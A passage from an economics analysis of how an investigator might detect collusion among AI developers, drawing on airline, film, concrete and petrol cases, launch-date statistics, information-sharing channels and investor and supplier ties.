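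An AI developer has a similar reason to launch a model at about the same time as a rival. Journalists and customers will compare the two models that week, and the rival won't get a month as the undisputed leader. But the analogy is loose, because a flight leaves once, while a model stays on sale for months.

### Flights in Norway and the United States

Norway opened its domestic air routes to competition in stages, which gave Salvanes and colleagues a natural experiment. Before October 1987 every route had a single airline. From April 1994 domestic airlines could enter any route and choose their own fares and timetables. The researchers compared six routes that kept one airline throughout with six that gained a second, over three winters. For each timetable, they assumed one passenger wanted to leave every minute and added up the waiting times, which are longer when flights are bunched together.

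After 1994, flights bunched more on the routes with two airlines. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, but it was stronger for business travel on the four largest of these routes.

Meanwhile, the two airlines, SAS and Braathens SAFE, hardly competed on business fares. Their full fare had not changed since deregulation. They discussed it regularly, saying that tickets valid on both airlines needed a common price, and Braathens said publicly that it would match any SAS offer within an hour. Economists call it semicollusion when firms collude on one thing and compete on another. Salvanes, Steen and Sørgard (2003), in *Collude, Compete, or Both?*, tested for it using prices and capacity. They rejected the hypothesis that the airlines colluded on both, but found their behaviour consistent with collusion on price alone.

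Salvanes and colleagues think it makes sense for the Norwegian airlines to collude on fares while competing on departure times, because an airline can change its fares daily but its timetable only twice a year. Rivals can therefore retaliate much faster against a price cut than against a new timetable. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can cut an API price overnight but need months to train a better model. If they behaved like the airlines, they would compete to launch models while keeping prices high, so launches close together would not rule out collusion on price.

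In the United States, too, flights bunched more on routes with more airlines. Borenstein and Netz (1999), in *Why do all the flights leave at 8 am?*, found this in timetables from both 1975, when the government regulated fares, and 1986, when it no longer did. Theory suggests that the effect should have been stronger under fixed fares, but it was stronger in 1986. Salvanes and colleagues suggest that the spread of hub airports may be the reason. If so, changes in airlines' networks altered the timetables as much as any change in competition did.

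### Films and crowded weekends

Film studios are a closer comparison, because they spend heavily on each product and ticket prices hardly vary. Einav (2002), in *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, studied films released nationwide in the United States from 1985 to 1999. The average film earned almost 40 per cent of its box-office revenue in its first week, so a studio could lose a lot of revenue by opening a film alongside a stronger one. The studios still crowded their biggest films into a few holiday weekends. Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, found that the studios would have earned more by moving some of these releases by one or two weeks.

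The 2002 draft also estimates that the studios could have raised their total revenue by at most about 14.4 per cent by rearranging the calendar together. Part of that gain would have come from correcting their mistaken beliefs about when people want to go to the cinema, which they could have done without colluding. Einav adds that directors and actors often lobby for a traditional date, and that a manager who follows tradition is less likely to be blamed for a flop, so some bunching may be habit.

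Ownership seems to affect release dates. Corts (2001), in *The Strategic Effects of Vertical Market Structure*, examined every film in wide release in the United States in 1995 and 1996. When several firms were involved, they generally failed to schedule their films efficiently, but the production divisions of a single studio behaved like parts of one firm. This is what the theory predicts, and it suggests that an investigator can use the spacing between launches by the same owner as a benchmark for the spacing between rivals' launches.

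Independent firms also space their releases. In 1992 Columbia moved *A Few Good Men* to 11 December, the date Twentieth Century Fox had chosen for *Hoffa*. Both films starred Jack Nicholson, and Fox moved *Hoffa* to Christmas Day. ZEW's *Strategic Change of a Movie's Release Date Drives up Sales* reports that rescheduling a film facing strong competition tends to increase its sales by up to $6 million. Belleflamme and Paolini (2015) show that two independent studios may either open together at the peak of demand or stagger their films, with the bigger spender taking the better date. Cinemas can also influence the calendar. *At the Movies* shows how revenue-sharing contracts give a cinema owner reason to consider how one film affects another's sales.

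Film distributors in Spain did not space their releases independently. They exchanged planned release dates through a trade federation, which enabled them to avoid opening popular films on the same day, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In May 2006 the Spanish competition court fined the federation €900,000. It also fined five distributors €2.4 million each for cartel-like practices, Screen Daily reported, although the head of one of them denied any agreement on terms. The investigation began with a complaint from cinema owners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spain Court Says Studios Fixed Prices*. The dates alone would have been weak evidence of coordination, because each distributor had its own reasons to avoid a rival's premiere.

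The same-owner benchmark works less well for AI. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and o3 two days later. In August it released its open-weight model gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. If a developer doesn't space out its own launches, an investigator has little reason to expect a cartel to do so. These models were partly for different customers, and a crowded launch week hurts a developer less than it hurts a studio, because a model can keep winning customers for months.

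### Are matching launch dates a coincidence?

Before explaining why AI launches bunch, an investigator should check whether they bunch more than chance would predict. Suppose a rival releases ten models a year on random dates. The days within three days of a given launch, including the launch day itself, make up a window of seven days. The chance that at least one of the rival's models falls in that window is

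1 − (1 − 7/365)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A developer that launches ten models a year should therefore expect about two matches. Three or more would occur by chance 25 per cent of the time, four or more 8 per cent and five or more 2 per cent. Five matches in ten would be reasonable grounds to reject the idea that the two firms choose their dates independently.

Chance matches become much more common as the number of rivals grows. With three rivals releasing ten models each, the probability that a given launch has a match rises to 44 per cent, and at least five launches in ten would have one nearly half the time. An investigator who searches the whole industry should therefore expect to find many matches by chance alone.

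The main language-model launches by three developers in 2025 give the test some real dates:

| Developer | Launches in 2025 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 31 Jan, 27 Feb, 14 Apr, 16 Apr, 5 Aug, 7 Aug, 12 Nov, 11 Dec | 45 days |
| Anthropic | 24 Feb, 22 May, 5 Aug, 29 Sep, 15 Oct, 24 Nov | 55 days |
| Google | 5 Feb, 25 Mar, 17 Apr, 18 Nov, 17 Dec | 79 days |

Two of Anthropic's six launches fell within three days of an OpenAI launch. Chance would produce at least two matches about 21 per cent of the time, given OpenAI's eight launch dates. Adding Google's launches brings the total to three matches in eleven, which is no more unusual. The 2025 dates on this list are compatible with independent timing.

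But the number of matches depends on which launches and dates the investigator uses. The list leaves out OpenAI's video model Sora 2, which came out on 30 September, the day after Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Including it raises Anthropic's matches to three in six and cuts the probability of a result at least that extreme from 21 to 6 per cent. Google's only match, the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 April, disappears if the investigator uses the general release in June instead. An investigator should therefore decide which launches and dates to count before looking for matches.

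Same-day launches attract the most attention. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, collected 47 major releases by eight developers between late 2022 and August 2025. Those releases form 1,081 pairs over roughly 980 days, so about one pair would fall on the same day by chance.

OpenAI and Anthropic have launched models on the same day at least three times, on 5 August 2025, 5 February 2026 and 22 September 2026. If each had released ten models a year at random over 2025 and 2026, three or more same-day launches would occur about 2 per cent of the time. Allowing for the rarity of weekend launches raises this to 4 per cent, and assuming 15 models a year each raises it further, to 25 per cent. The three dates are suggestive, but people noticed them because they matched, so they aren't a fair test by themselves. A better test would set the rules for counting now and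 apply them to launches in 2027.

### What else could line up the dates

Even if a test clearly showed that the pattern of release dates was not due to chance, it would not distinguish rivalry from coordination, because in both cases one firm's date depends on the other's. Dates can also line up when neither firm is responding to the other.

Conferences are the most obvious common cause of releases that fall close together. Google opened its annual developer conference on 20 May 2025, and Anthropic launched Claude 4 at its own developer event two days later. Both firms may have found May a good time to bring programmers together. If several developers receive a new generation of processors in the same quarter, they may finish training at about the same time. Developers may also have to wait for the same outside testers, or want to finish before the Christmas holidays.

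An investigator can allow for seasons by shuffling each developer's launches among the weekdays of the same month thousands of times and counting the matches in each shuffled calendar. If the real calendar has more matches than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, seasons and weekdays are unlikely to explain the excess. Shuffling would not remove the effect of a conference, which falls in a particular week, so the investigator would have to exclude launches around conferences or treat them separately.

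Because launch plans leak, rivalry is a plausible explanation even for release dates that are very close together. Björkegren mentions a prediction market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5. The odds began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch. A rival with a finished model could have seen the odds move and chosen its own release date without speaking to anyone at OpenAI.

Contrary to the simple theory, coordinated firms might also choose to launch together, so that neither gets ahead. Buyers who sued two graphics chip makers in 2006 alleged that the companies had coordinated launches as well as prices. Such an agreement would hurt customers mainly by delaying both products, but a calendar of actual launches doesn't show when a product could have been ready.

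Planned release dates would help more than actual ones. Einav collected the dates that film studios announced in advance, typically five to six months before a film opened, and found that studios often changed them for strategic reasons. AI developers seldom announce dates that early, so an investigator would need their internal calendars. If the developers are competing, one company's records should show that it changed its plans after news of another's launch leaked or became public. If they are coordinating, the records should show that each knew the other's date before any outsider could have.

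### Do laggards speed up?

Economists may learn more about competition from the pace of improvement than from launch dates. In a research race, a developer that falls behind has reason to work faster. An economist can test this by recording how far each firm trails the leader each month, then checking whether firms further behind are more likely to improve their products soon afterwards.

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) measured progress in hard disk drives from 1971 to 1988 by how densely they stored data, and found that firms behind the leader were more likely to improve than the leader was. A race should produce this pattern, but the same test could mislead when applied to AI. A developer that has just launched a model is usually near the front and unlikely to launch another next month, while one whose last model is old is usually behind and due for a replacement.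 Developers that are behind would therefore appear to speed up even if every developer followed a fixed schedule and ignored the others.

The same problem affects counts of how often the lead changes. Epoch AI counted 17 lead changes from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every 50 days. Fierce competition could produce that many, but three developers taking turns to release a new best model, each on a five-month schedule, would also produce about 17 in those 28 months without reacting to each other. So would three that had agreed to take turns, as bid-rigging cartels sometimes do. The count is better evidence against an understanding that protected one leader or stopped research altogether.

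An investigator can compare each developer with its own usual schedule. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and press reports soon afterwards described an internal "code red" at OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, only 29 days after GPT-5.1, whereas the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had been 97 days. OpenAI appears to have sped up because it was behind, and the reported alarm inside the company makes that explanation more convincing than the dates alone would. But this is only one episode, and a model released in December must have been well advanced by November, so OpenAI could have hurried the launch but probably not most of the research.

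In principle, a developer could punish a rival for breaking a tacit understanding by launching a model sooner, just as it could by cutting its price. But it can raise the price again once the punishment is over, whereas customers who have had a better model will expect the next one to be at least as good. Faster launches would therefore be a poor way to restore a slower pace.

Some competing firms show little sign of racing. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, used internal records from ten large drug companies to study spending on individual research programmes. Once they allowed for common causes, such as a new scientific opportunity, a company's spending was only weakly related to its rivals'. Companies also tended to have more success when their rivals did, probably because they learned from each other's discoveries. A developer that keeps to its schedule when a rival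 pulls ahead may therefore be following its own plans, so its lack of response is not a sign of collusion.

This study also shows why an investigator would want spending records for AI research. If several developers increased their training budgets after a rival's breakthrough, they might be trying to catch up, or the breakthrough might have shown them that a method worked. Only the first reason depends on competition. The budgets alone would not show which reason applied, but internal documents explaining the increases might.

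Slower innovation does not always indicate weaker competition either. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) used a model of the personal-computer processor market to calculate what would have happened if Intel had not faced competition from AMD. Processor quality would have improved 4.2 per cent faster, but higher prices would have left consumers worse off by $12 billion a year.

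Even without a rival, Intel would have kept innovating because people who already owned a computer would only buy another if the new processor was clearly better. It could also have charged more for each improvement. AI customers mostly rent models by the token or the month, so a developer doesn't have to persuade them to replace something they own, and a monopoly in AI would have less reason to keep improving than Intel did. Still, the Intel result means economists can't treat every slowdown in progress as harm from collusion, or every speedup as proof of rivalry.

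### How visible would a slowdown be?

Suppose the leading developers did jointly slow their research, as some of their executives proposed in September 2026. An outsider would look for the effect in capability scores. Epoch AI's general index, which combines results from many tests, has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If the developers cut that rate by 30 per cent, the best score would fall behind the old trend as follows:

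| Months after the cut | Gain at the old pace | Gain at the slower pace | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| 24 | 28.0 | 19.6 | 8.4 |

A shortfall of about 2 points after six months is no bigger than the average gain from one new leading model. Epoch AI counted 17 lead changes in 28 months. At 14 points a year, the index would have risen by about 33 points in that time, or just under 2 points per lead change. One launch delayed from June to July could therefore make the whole industry appear to have slowed, and one early launch could hide a real slowdown.

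If the best score normally differs from its trend by about 2 points, an investigator who wanted to see a 4-point shortfall would have to wait nearly a year. In practice the wait would be longer, because models released soon after the cut would have been mostly trained before it. If this added six months, convincing evidence would take about a year and a half to appear.

Counting lead changes would not reveal a slowdown much sooner. At the recent average, an investigator should expect 3.6 lead changes in six months. If a 30 per cent slowdown reduced them in proportion, the expected number would be about 2.6. If lead changes arrive at random, an investigator who treated two or fewer as a sign of a slowdown would detect one of this size 53 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 30 per cent of the time when there was none.

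Even a clear slowdown in the data could have causes other than collusion. Developers may run short of chips, or further improvements may become harder to find. The tests behind the index may also stop distinguishing between models once most models can answer nearly every question. Any of these could slow measured progress at all the leading developers at once.

Developers outside the suspected group offer a partial check. If the leaders slowed down while open-weight developers kept gaining 14 points a year, the gap between them would shrink by about 4 points in a year, whereas a general shortage of chips or ideas should slow both groups. But if open-weight developers do depend on copying the leaders, a slowdown among the leaders would slow them too, and the gap might not shrink. The gap might also shrink because open-weight developers had improved their methods, which could be mistaken for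 a slowdown among the leaders.

Public scores also cover only the models that developers release. A company could keep a finished model for internal use, which would slow the index without slowing its research. It could also release a backlog of finished models during a pause in training, and the index would keep rising for months. Records of how many chips each developer used for training would show cuts within weeks, including the training pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026. However, the developers and their cloud suppliers hold those records.

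## Fourth step: what rivals tell each other

Firms need information about their rivals to collude. They have to settle on terms, notice when somebody breaks them, and retaliate in a way the others recognise as punishment. Prices and launch dates show what each developer did, but not what it knew about its rivals at the time. An economist can trace the information that passed between them to work out which forms of collusion were feasible. Sometimes this also turns up evidence of an agreement, which a price chart can't provide.

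### What firms need to know

Suppose one of four equal firms sees its monthly sales fall from 100 to 80. It can't tell from that figure alone whether customers bought less or a rival undercut it. If trade statistics show that industry sales fell from 400 to 320, its share is still 25 per cent and it has no reason to retaliate. If industry sales are still 400, its share has dropped to 20 per cent, so a rival has taken some of its customers. It would need figures for each firm to find out which one.

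Such statistics can be worth a lot to colluding firms. In the earlier example, four firms that could see one another's output would never have needed a price war, and colluding would have been worth over a third more to each of them.

In a 1995 report for the European Commission, the economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Xavier Vives analysed when sharing information is likely to help firms collude. Economists usually ask first whether the information is public, because buyers can use a public price list to shop around, whereas a private exchange helps only the sellers. Economists also ask whether the information concerns the past or the future. Past figures help firms check on one another, while plans help them settle on terms, particularly if a firm can change its plans before any customer relies on them.

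Figures for individual firms make collusion easier than industry totals do, but a total can help too. If there are only two firms, each can subtract its own sales from the total to learn the other's. Information about prices, sales or capacity is more useful to a cartel than technical information, such as a description of a security flaw.

### When publishing prices raised them

In the early 1990s, Denmark's two largest producers of ready-mixed concrete had almost identical list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts. The competition authority thought buyers would get better deals if they could see what others really paid. It collected invoices from 18 plants and published each plant's prices for two grades of concrete, usually about three months late. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that average prices rose by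 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

Other explanations for the price rise fit poorly. Construction recovered in 1994, but concrete output stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987 the plants had produced over 50 per cent more while using only about 41 per cent of their capacity. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the competing plants, and those plants' prices also converged. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after finding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

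The data begin in January 1994, after the authority had decided to publish prices, so they don't show how prices were moving before then. But the average price of all Danish concrete rose much less than the published prices did, so a general rise in demand or costs is unlikely to have caused the increase in published prices.

The Danish result also casts some doubt on the earlier calculation about secret price cuts. For two patient firms, a cut had to stay hidden for 23 quarters to be worth making, so somewhat faster detection should hardly matter, but in Denmark it seems to have mattered a great deal. Confidential discounts may have stayed hidden for much longer than assumed in the theory, or the firms may have lacked a common reference price until the authority gave them one. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that AI developers know one another's negotiated discounts just because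 they bid for the same customers.

Companies that analyse business spending could reveal those discounts by accident. Ramp, whose figures showed token prices falling in 2026, can see what its customers actually pay. Developers could learn little about any particular rival from an average across all of them. But a quarterly table of the average price paid to each developer would closely resemble the Danish newsletter.

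Chile's petrol market shows that the effect of publishing prices depends on how often buyers check them. In 2012 the government required petrol stations to post their prices on a website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. Regions joined in stages, so *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) compares places that had joined with places that hadn't. Stations' margins, measured as the pump price minus the refinery price and tax, rose by 9 per cent on average. They rose least, and sometimes fell, where drivers most often searched for prices on a smartphone app. These tended to be richer areas, so poorer drivers lost the most.

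Disclosure has also made markets more competitive. Luco cites a study of Italian motorways, where signs showing nearby stations' prices reduced margins by 20 per cent. Drivers could compare prices without looking them up. In Israel, supermarket prices fell several months after shops had to publish them online. But harm can take years to appear. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, took twelve years to learn to coordinate through a scheme that made them report the next day's prices.

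Public price lists probably affect AI customers unevenly too. OpenRouter's software can compare hosts' prices automatically, so its users hardly need to search. A company that has its own contract and has built its software around one model compares prices much less often, and is more likely to be worse off if developers use the lists to watch each other.

Taking information away from one firm can also weaken competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies a petrol case in which a settlement cut off one retailer from detailed data on rivals' prices while the others kept their access. Margins then rose. The researchers argue that a retailer that can't see its rivals' prices can't respond to every change, so its commitment to a high price is more believable. A regulator that excluded a single AI developer from a data exchange might therefore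 weaken competition.

### Sugar refiners and airlines

In 2001 the economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin published a study of notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, a trade association that included nearly all the cane sugar refiners in the United States. It began work at the end of 1927, and in 1936 the Supreme Court ruled against its main practices. The Institute had refiners announce their prices openly and give up secret concessions, but it didn't set prices or output. It also standardised other terms of sale so that a refiner couldn't easily disguise a price cut.

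The refiners used the meetings to decide whether unfamiliar practices broke the rules, and to explain actions that others might have mistaken for cheating. Some cheated anyway, and the others retaliated only mildly. In simple models of collusion, by contrast, fear of a price war stops anyone from cheating. The refiners' behavior suggests that talking can partly replace punishment, because it lets firms clear up misunderstandings without starting a price war.

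If AI developers were colluding, they would often need to explain their actions to each other, for example when one of them raised its usage limits. An investigator reading the minutes of an AI industry group should therefore look for discussions of fair business practice as well as prices.

US airlines found a way to discuss fares without meeting. They sent their fares to a jointly owned clearing house, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which distributed them to every airline and to travel agents' booking systems. The economist Severin Borenstein later described how this worked as a negotiation. An airline could file a fare increase that took effect weeks later, see whether its rivals filed the same one, and change or withdraw it before any passenger had paid it. An airline could also attach matching codes to fares on different routes to hint that it would drop a discount on a route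 important to a rival if the rival dropped a discount on a route important to the first airline.

The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) sets out the case against eight airlines. Two settled at the start, and the other six followed in March 1994. According to MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994), the department said that the airlines' fare-publishing system had raised the cost of tickets by more than $1 billion between 1988 and 1992. No court tested that estimate. The settlements restricted advance announcements of fare increases. The economist Amalia Miller later found that fares fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement, and the airlines may have found other ways to coordinate.

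A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) speech cited the case as a warning about markets where rivals can quickly see and respond to one another's prices. The market for API access is one of these. Developers also announce some price changes in advance. In a log of these announcements, Anthropic's cancelled increase for Claude Sonnet 5 looks much like an airline withdrawing a fare increase that its rivals had refused to match.

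The resemblance is probably superficial. Airlines repeatedly filed and revised future fares, often when passengers had little use for the information, but a company choosing an AI model for its software needs to know next month's price. OpenAI's price cut had also given Anthropic a competitive reason to cancel. It would be more suspicious if two developers announced increases for the same date and kept revising them until the figures matched.

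### Shared data services and the law

In the United States, exchanging information is legally riskier than tacit collusion. Carstensen (2020) points out in *Information Exchange* that rivals can't exchange information without an understanding that they will do so, and this already meets the Sherman Act's requirement of an agreement. Courts must still decide whether the exchange restrained trade. Unless it was part of a plan to fix prices, they usually weigh its likely harm against its benefits.

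For many years companies relied on a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the federal agencies would not normally sue. A 1996 statement on health care covered price and cost surveys run by an outside party, provided the data were more than three months old. At least five firms had to contribute to each figure, none could account for more than a quarter of it, and no individual firm's data could be identifiable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not have met these conditions by themselves, because they are only three firms.

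The agencies withdrew the statement in 2023. By July 2026 they were rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Several former enforcers quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wanted the safe harbours back, and one said the case law had become less clear since the withdrawal.

Much of the recent litigation concerns companies that collect data from competing firms and sell those firms advice based on it. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use non-public data from a landlord's competitors when recommending a rent. It could still train its models on such data that was at least a year old.

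Two appeals courts have ruled on cases about hotel software supplied by Cendyn. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case brought by guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, who did not claim that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar case against casino hotels in Atlantic City, holding that the guests had described a plausible conspiracy in which the hotels fed confidential pricing data into shared software.

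Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a law firm's November review, derives one test from the two rulings. A claim can proceed if the software pools rivals' non-public data, but not if it uses each client's data separately. The firm admits that this test leaves much unclear about software that combines a client's own figures with data on the whole market.

The rulings may support even less than that. Before the appeal, the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired, so the Ninth Circuit decided only whether the hotels' separate software licences restrained trade. The Atlantic City guests have won the right to continue their case but still have to prove it.

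Agri Stats, a benchmarking service, collects figures from meat processors and sends them detailed reports comparing their results, but it doesn't recommend prices. The Justice Department sued it in September 2023, alleging that chicken, pork and turkey processors used the reports to limit competition and could often identify the rivals behind anonymous entries. The department also alleged that Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to meat buyers. No court had tried these claims by the end of 2025. If they are true, almost every feature of the service would worry economists, because its data were private, recent, detailed for each firm and partly about prices.

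In Europe, exchanging information may itself be a concerted practice. Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission is preparing at least one case on pricing algorithms. In February 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider.

### Channels between AI developers

AI developers can learn about one another in public and in private. Applying the economists' questions to the main channels gives the following picture.

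| Channel | Who receives the information | What it can reveal | Use in policing collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price lists | Everyone | Current and some future list prices | High for list prices, none for discounts |
| System cards | Everyone | Test results for a new model | Low, because they appear at launch |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities | None for prices, some for research if reports cover unreleased models |
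| Data on distillation | Participating developers | Attempts to copy their models | Very low |
| Joint safety tests | The developers involved, then often the public | How a rival's model behaves | Low for models already on sale |
| Shared outside evaluators | The evaluator | Unreleased models and likely launch dates | High if the evaluator passes this on |
| Staff moves | The new employer | Whatever the employee knows | Irregular |

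Price lists are the only regular source of price information in the table, and they are public. Developers colluding on list prices would hardly need a private channel to check that rivals were complying, so finding no secret exchange would rule out very little. Finding a secret exchange of negotiated discounts would be much more significant, because developers can't otherwise observe those discounts reliably.

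System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests, would do little to help rivals police a research slowdown. A developer that abandoned the slowdown could train for months before publishing one. System cards also rarely state how much computing went into training, the figure rivals would most want to check.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023. Under an agreement announced in 2025, its members share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and capabilities of concern. A report that criminals have bypassed a model's safeguards doesn't reveal the developer's prices or plans. But if a developer warned its rivals that a model still in training had become much better at hacking, the rivals would also learn how far its research had progressed.

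City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun using the Forum to share information about distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Distillation can be far cheaper than developing a model independently. The shared information is about outsiders who try to copy their models, so it would do little to help the three developers monitor one another's prices or research.

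They could still affect competition in another way. If distillation helps open-weight models keep up with closed ones, the three companies could protect their prices by jointly obstructing distillation, without discussing prices. City AM describes the effort as a way to protect the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese rivals.

There is also an innocent explanation. Each developer has its own reason to stop customers from copying its model in breach of its terms of service, and a developer that spots a network of fake accounts can save the others work by describing it. Banks share information about fraud for similar reasons. The legal risk would be greater if the developers agreed on which customers to refuse instead of each deciding for itself.

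An investigator could look for an effect of the sharing in the gap between open-weight and closed models. The increase that Epoch AI estimated had happened by January 2026, before the reported sharing, so the sharing can't have caused it. It might have caused any further increase after April, but export controls on chips or a good year for the leading laboratories could also widen the gap. The timing of price changes gives no sign of harm, since the cuts of summer 2026 came after the reported sharing.

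Joint safety tests reveal more about how a rival's model works. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Because the models were already on sale, the tests revealed little about future products. If the companies tested each other's unreleased models, each would learn roughly what the other was about to launch, and when.

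Outside evaluators often have this information. In late 2024, for example, government safety institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States tested both an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. The embedded evaluators that developers proposed in September 2026 would probably see more. Like the company behind a shared pricing tool, an evaluator that serves several rivals holds confidential data from competing firms, and the danger depends on what it passes on.

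Even a very short message could be enough to sustain collusion. Suppose three developers agreed to limit the computing they used for training, and an evaluator inspected their records every month. If the evaluator told each company only whether the others had stayed within the limit, they could police the agreement almost perfectly without learning anything about one another's methods, customers or prices. Restricting an exchange to technical information would not prevent this.

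Employees who change jobs can carry detailed knowledge of research plans and launch dates, but it soon goes out of date. A developer checking whether rivals are keeping to a tacit understanding would need fresh information every few months, and it can't count on the right person leaving a rival when it needs that information. Frequent moves are also a sign that developers are competing for staff. When a company hires a whole research team, authorities may worry more about the loss of a competitor than about the information. According to Mayer Brown, the UK competition authority used its merger rules to review Microsoft's hiring of nearly all the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, and cleared it.

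### The case for sharing safety information

Stopping rivals from sharing information also has drawbacks. If criminals find a way to make one developer's model help with a cyberattack, they will probably try it on the others. A warning could prevent harm at every company while revealing almost nothing about the sender's business. The US agencies accepted this reasoning in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which, according to Mondaq, found that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them, not prices, costs, output, customers or strategy.

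Much of what the Frontier Model Forum reportedly shares seems to fit that description. Discussions of release dates, training budgets or the pace of research don't, because they concern what each company will produce and when. Mondaq describes these as legally riskier, even when they are held for safety reasons. The statement guides only the agencies' decisions about whom to sue. Customers can sue too, and a court may find the guidance persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

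Companies can reduce the risk by limiting what they share and continuing to make commercial decisions independently. An investigator could check whether they do this by finding out who received the information. A security engineer who reads about a new attack can fix the company's model but has little influence over its prices. If the report also went to the executives who set launch dates, and they moved a date soon afterwards, the investigator would want to know what else it contained.

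## Shared chip suppliers, cloud providers and investors

Developers can act alike without communicating because they deal with the same companies. Most of them depend on Nvidia's chips, run their models on a few large clouds and have raised money from some of the same investors. If chip prices rise, the developers' own prices may rise together without any collusion. A company that owns part of a rival has less to gain from taking that rival's customers, so it may compete less hard even if the two have no understanding. A supplier that deals with several developers can also pass assurances from one to another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub, and courts can treat it as a cartel.

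### Who supplies and owns whom

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a chain that runs from chip makers through cloud providers to the developers of models. In a competitive market, they argue, every layer would have several rivals and no company would operate on more than one. The actual market looks very different:

| Company | Has invested in | Supplies chips or computing to | Models of its own |
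|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, and the Copilot assistant |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nova |
| Google | Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI | Gemini |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Nearly every developer | Nemotron (open-weight) |
| SpaceX | Owns xAI | Anthropic | Grok |

All five supply Anthropic, and all five have models that compete with Claude to some degree.

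Microsoft's tie to OpenAI is the oldest of the large ones. In October 2025 Microsoft valued its stake of roughly 27 per cent at about $135 billion, according to eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract*. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue. The two companies loosened the arrangement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's technology would run until 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. The 20 per cent payments now have an overall cap and are guaranteed only through 2030, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

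Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Index.vn reports. Amazon already had a large stake in Anthropic, which added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion in Anthropic, respectively. Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic in March 2025, when the New York Times reported the figure from court filings, though later funding rounds have probably changed it.

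Developers also rent computing power from direct rivals. OpenAI began buying it from Google in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic signed a $45 billion deal with SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, according to Shishene Jing, a former FTC official.

Few of these links include a board seat. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 to July 2024, and Google's stake in Anthropic carried no voting rights or board seat. US law restricts one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, but a supplier can learn as much through its contract as a director can at a board meeting. Jing points out that a company renting out computing can learn when its customer trains models and how much capacity it uses. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that the cloud partners of OpenAI and Anthropic had access to sensitive technical and business information that others might lack.

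### When everyone's costs rise

An investigator who sees several developers raise prices together should first check what happened to the prices of chips, memory, electricity and cloud computing. Developers depend on these inputs to different degrees, so a real cost shock should affect some developers more than others.

Suppose computing makes up 60 per cent of the cost of running a model, and the rental price of Nvidia chips rises by 20 per cent. The cost of running a model then rises by 12 per cent for a developer that rents only Nvidia chips, by 6 per cent for one that uses them for half its work, and not at all for one that designs its own chips. If customers' price elasticity stays the same and the developers set prices independently, their prices should rise by roughly those percentages.

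The third developer might still raise its price somewhat, because its rivals have become more expensive. In the two-seller market, a seller whose costs hadn't changed raised its price less than half as much as the rival whose costs had gone up. A full 12 per cent rise by all three would therefore need another explanation.

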